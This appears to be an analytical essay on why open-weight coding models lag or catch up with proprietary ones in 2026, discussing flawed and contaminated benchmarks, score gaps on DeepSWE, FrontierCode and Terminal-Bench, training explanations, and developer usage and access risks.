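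OpenAI commissioned the human checking behind SWE-bench Verified, but stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

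In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name never appears in the issue. In another, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three issues in one pull request. The problem text describes only one, but the tests check all three. Builders of training environments struggle with the same faults, which remained here after three people had reviewed each task.

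The audit implies about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining tasks but none of these would score 83.6%, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have remembered the developers' fixes or guessed the hidden requirements from the project's style. Some tasks may also have been easier than the reviewers thought. In any case, differences between scores near the top no longer reliably show which model is better at repairing software.

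OpenAI found clear signs of memorization when it had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, trying to get them to recall the fixes. GPT-5.2 reproduced one Django fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that an Astropy fix had changed, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix from the task's ID alone. All three models are proprietary, so the audit doesn't show whether open-weight models remember more or less, and nobody can simply subtract the effect of memorization from the gap.

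Contamination distorts comparisons of the same model before and after training less than comparisons between model families, because both versions of the model saw the same public code during pretraining. Most of the experiments with environments compare a model before and after training.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Agents and a researcher counted 200 faulty tasks, while human engineers counted 249. The engineers were more likely to notice tests that check too little, which let incomplete repairs pass and inflate models' scores.

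### The gap on newer coding tests

DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, uses original tasks instead of mined pull requests. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks in 91 repositories and five languages, with hand-written tests that check what the program does rather than how the code is written. The task authors never submitted their solutions to those repositories, so a model is less likely to have seen them.

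Another replacement, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. Maintainers write detailed criteria for each task. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and otherwise its score reflects how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, keeps the 132 tasks private.

The table below compares leading open-weight and proprietary models on these tests and on Terminal-Bench 4, a much harder version of the command-line benchmark. The May results are from Datacurve, and the September results are from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Moonshot ran Terminal-Bench in October, and Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode 2.0.

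| Benchmark | Date (2026) | Open-weight model | Proprietary model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | May | Kimi K2.6, 24% | GPT-5.5, 70% | 46 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | September | Kimi K3, 68.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% | 5.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | September | Kimi K3, 44.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | September | Kimi K3, 21.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% | 36.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4% | 0.7 |
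| FrontierCode 2.0 | October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | 18 |

The gap between open-weight and proprietary coding agents ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 points, and it can change within weeks. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, about three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. The gap grew to 34 points on version 4, because version 2.1 was easier and had left the better model little room to score higher. K3.1 Pro then closed most of that gap in October. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench separately and ranked K3.1 Pro first, with 67%.

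The leading open-weight and proprietary models also had similar scores on DeepSWE by November. LLM Reference lists 75.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Each company tested its own model, and they used different scaffolds (Moonshot ran Kimi in Anthropic's Claude Code), so the difference of about one point means very little.

Open-weight models compare less favourably on FrontierCode 2.0, where Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of everyone else, including other companies with proprietary models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3% in Cognition's own test, Meta's Muse Wonder 24.3% and Grok 4.7 28.6%, all close to DeepSeek's 28%.

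Small open-data agents are much further behind. TMax, a 9-billion-parameter model whose developers published everything they used for its terminal training, scored 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.3% for Kimi K3. Much of the difference comes from size, since Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many parameters. A small group's best model can be years behind even when the best open-weight model is only months behind.

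Results were different in an older comparison, run in early 2026 on 300 SWE-rebench V2 tasks mined from GitHub. GLM-4.7 finished only about four points behind Claude Opus 4.5 (21.3% against 25.2%). MiniMax-M2.1, another open-weight model, solved 19.2%, ahead of the proprietary Gemini 3 Flash (18.1%) and GPT-5.2 (17.0%), although Badertdinov and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 only at medium reasoning effort.

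That test probably understated the gap. Every model scores zero on an impossible task, so if half of the 300 tasks were impossible as written, the four-point difference would be eight points on the rest. GLM-4.7 also helped judge which issues were clear enough to keep, and this might have favoured it slightly. But gpt-oss-120b, another judge, came last, so any advantage can't have been large.

The public SWE-rebench leaderboard uses newer tasks to reduce contamination. In December 2025, it ranked GLM-4.7 as the strongest open model, alongside the proprietary GPT-5.1-codex. By July, Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a benchmark of work expected from senior engineers, described Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 as delivering "last-gen performance at low cost". Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, also puts the model's overall performance below that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

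### Pretraining, size and computing

A shortage of environments is only one possible reason for these gaps. Proprietary laboratories may also have better pretraining, larger models or more computing power for reinforcement learning, and they can learn from the users of their coding products. Some open-weight developers may be narrowing the gaps by distilling proprietary models. Most of these factors change together with each new release, so their effects are hard to separate.

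One way to test whether pretraining is the limit is to keep the same pretrained model and improve only its post-training. If pretraining is the limit, the gains should soon stop. Moonshot AI came close to running this test with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". K3 scored 21.5% on Terminal-Bench 4 in a September test by Cognition, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% in an October test by Moonshot. The two companies' results for GPT-6 Astra agree to within half a point, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

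Pretraining therefore didn't keep Kimi K3 so far behind on terminal tasks. Neither did model size, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3. A weaker base model might not have improved as much, though. K3 was larger than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, and much of the jump from 24% to 68.5% on DeepSWE may have come from size and pretraining.

Pretraining may matter more outside coding. On HLE-Diamond, a set of exam questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Half of the questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. None requires an agent to repair a repository, so a lack of coding environments can't directly explain the 31-point gap.

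The leading proprietary laboratories don't publish their models' parameter counts, so researchers can't directly compare the sizes of open-weight and proprietary models. Among open-weight models, size clearly matters. In a comparison by Mozilla, the best model that fit on a single server scored about ten points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fit on a single GPU scored 23 points below. This is a good reason to exclude small academic agents from any comparison meant to measure the effect of environments, unless the proprietary model is also small.

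The effect of computing for reinforcement learning is harder to separate from that of environments, because each is of little use without the other. Moonshot used more computing for K3.1 Pro and also improved its training setup. It trained the model jointly in hundreds of subject areas, improved the sandboxes where attempts run, and built a shared system for checking environments. The result shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a strong open-weight model, but not which change mattered most.

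Cognition also trained Kimi K3 further, to make its commercial coding model SWE-2. The gains were much smaller:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Cognition's training added about six points on Terminal-Bench 4, while Moonshot's added about 44. Both companies started from the same model, so neither pretraining nor size can explain the difference. Moonshot may have used more compute, or its environments may have resembled the benchmark's tasks more closely.

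A proper experiment would train copies of one model, varying only the amount of compute, then only the number of environments. The CodeMidas experiment did part of this, but its runs were probably too short to settle the question. Training on a few thousand good environments raised MiMo-V2.5's DeepSWE score by 11.7 points, which gives a rough estimate of what that many environments can do. The gain was about a fifth of the gap to GPT-5.5, which led the benchmark with 70% in May.

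### What users might add

Companies that run coding products can see which changes developers accept, undo or ask the agent to redo. These data could teach a model things that a test suite doesn't cover, such as how large a change should be and which unwritten rules a project follows. FrontierCode measures some of these qualities. If user data are important, open-weight models should be further behind on FrontierCode than on tests that only check whether a program works. The results fit this fairly well: in October, the gap was 18 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and less than one point on Terminal-Bench 4.

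Cognition's own model, SWE-2, complicates this explanation, because the company has users through Devin and also designed FrontierCode. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 54.6%, but only 23.9% against 45.5% on the harder version 2.0. Having a coding product was evidently not enough to keep up with the leaders, although Devin's users may provide much less data than those of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

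Training one model twice on the same tasks, once with records from a coding product and once without, would show decisively whether user data explain the gaps. Only a company with such records can do this, and it would have little reason to publish the result. User data fit the pattern of the gaps, but so do expensive environments with carefully written grading criteria, which Anthropic and OpenAI also buy.

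### Does distillation explain the short lag?

Distillation would instead narrow the gap. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as one way competitors catch up after a proprietary laboratory makes an advance. If open-weight developers depended on it entirely, their models would trail each proprietary release and rarely overtake it. They would also fall further behind if they lost access to the proprietary models they learn from.

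Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched the best proprietary models on Terminal-Bench 4 and DeepSWE. This is hard to explain by imitation alone, because a model that only copies another usually scores a little lower than the original. Moonshot attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning, although a model trained that way may have learned from a proprietary one first.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. Moonshot made its largest gains on coding benchmarks after February 2026, when Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude. These gains would show that Moonshot could progress without Claude if Anthropic had cut off its access completely. But OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models as late as September, a few weeks before K3.1 Pro appeared. Outsiders would need to know when access ended and compare the progress of accused and unaccused developers before and after that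 date.

### Testing the environment explanation

In Badertdinov and colleagues' early 2026 comparison, GLM-4.7 was furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 in Python, the language with the most public environments. If the number of environments were the main reason open-weight models are behind, the gap should be smaller in languages that have more of them.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-4.7 | Difference (points) |
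|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.1% | 27.2% | 8.9 |
| Scala | 19.4% | 11.7% | 7.7 |
| Rust | 28.9% | 24.4% | 4.5 |
| JavaScript | 26.7% | 26.1% | 0.6 |
| Go | 15.0% | 17.2% | −2.2 |

Each language has only 60 tasks, so chance could account for much of this pattern. Zhipu also trained GLM on private environments, which may be distributed across languages differently from the public ones. Still, if the gap were simply due to a shortage of environments, it should be smallest in Python, and there is no sign of that here.

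The size of a company's collection doesn't match the ranking of its models either. Alibaba has disclosed by far the largest collection, with more than 800,000 tasks, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu made the open-weight models that led the October index. Zhipu had reported just over 10,000 executable environments for GLM-5 a few months earlier. The companies may have built many more environments since then, and Alibaba may keep its strongest models proprietary. Still, a large stock of repair tasks doesn't guarantee the best coding model.

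A shortage of expensive environments fits the evidence better than a shortage of environments in general. Terminal tasks are relatively easy to generate and check automatically, and an open-weight model has caught up on them. FrontierCode 2.0 asks for larger changes that a maintainer would accept, and environments that can judge this are expensive because experts have to write and check the criteria. The leaders on that benchmark, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also known as major buyers of environments. Google and Meta have enormous computing power and pretraining experience, yet their models scored about as low as DeepSeek's.

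This pattern could also arise from differences in user data or in how much effort each company puts into coding. To isolate the effect of environments, a developer would have to add a set of expert-graded tasks to an open-weight model's training while holding compute constant, then test the model on unrelated repositories. Moonshot changed too many things at once in its work on K3.1 Pro for it to serve as that test.

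### What developers use

Open-weight models carry a large share of publicly visible traffic, whatever the benchmark gap. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models. Mozilla reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, ending Google's 51-week lead.

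OpenRouter's users probably favour open-weight models more than other developers do. Many companies buy Claude or GPT directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenRouter's figures exclude this use. The figures also include much work that isn't coding. Open-weight use is also large on Fireworks, a company that hosts these models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

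Proprietary models have a larger share of spending than of tokens, because tokens from open-weight models tend to cost less. If open-weight models processed two-thirds of all tokens at half the price of proprietary ones, they would receive only half of the money. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion and attribute its rise to coding and other agent work. Public figures don't separate spending on coding agents from other spending, so the share that goes to open-weight models is uncertain.

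In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50% of developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. The survey covered AI models in general. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, where real users depend on them.

The problems developers reported with open models had more to do with running them than with their abilities. Of those asked, 27% named computing costs, 26% security or legal requirements, and 24% maintenance, while only 17% said performance wasn't good enough. Proprietary providers handle most of the operating work and often include the security certifications that large companies require.

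A leading open-weight model is hard to run privately. The *Kimi K3* model card specifies four-bit weights. At half a byte for each of 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights alone take up about 1.4 TB. Most users will therefore rent an open-weight model from a host instead of downloading it, which in daily use is much like using a proprietary one.

Price is a common reason to choose open weights, but proprietary companies compete on price too. Willison gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's rates as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as Kimi and scored higher on the October index, 55 to 46. Open-weight prices can also rise. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

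For a company that builds products, the right to change a model can matter more than its price. Cognition could train Kimi K3 into SWE-2, a commercial coding agent, because it had the weights. SWE-2 came within a point of the proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 64% less to run, but it depends on an open-weight developer.

### Losing access

Users of proprietary models can lose access quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Companies that had built their coding work around either model had to switch to another, and prompts and tools tuned for one model may not work as well with a different one.

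Neither Anthropic nor a government can remotely withdraw weights that someone has already downloaded. Someone who rents an open-weight model can also move to another host if the first stops offering it. These protections are strongest for models that already exist. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A later government could still impose one, and a developer can stop publishing weights or change the licence for its next version.

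A downloaded model also falls behind if nobody can improve it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires, so users can't rebuild these models. Even if the original developer never releases another model, a group with its own executable environments can at least continue the training, as Cognition did with Kimi K3.
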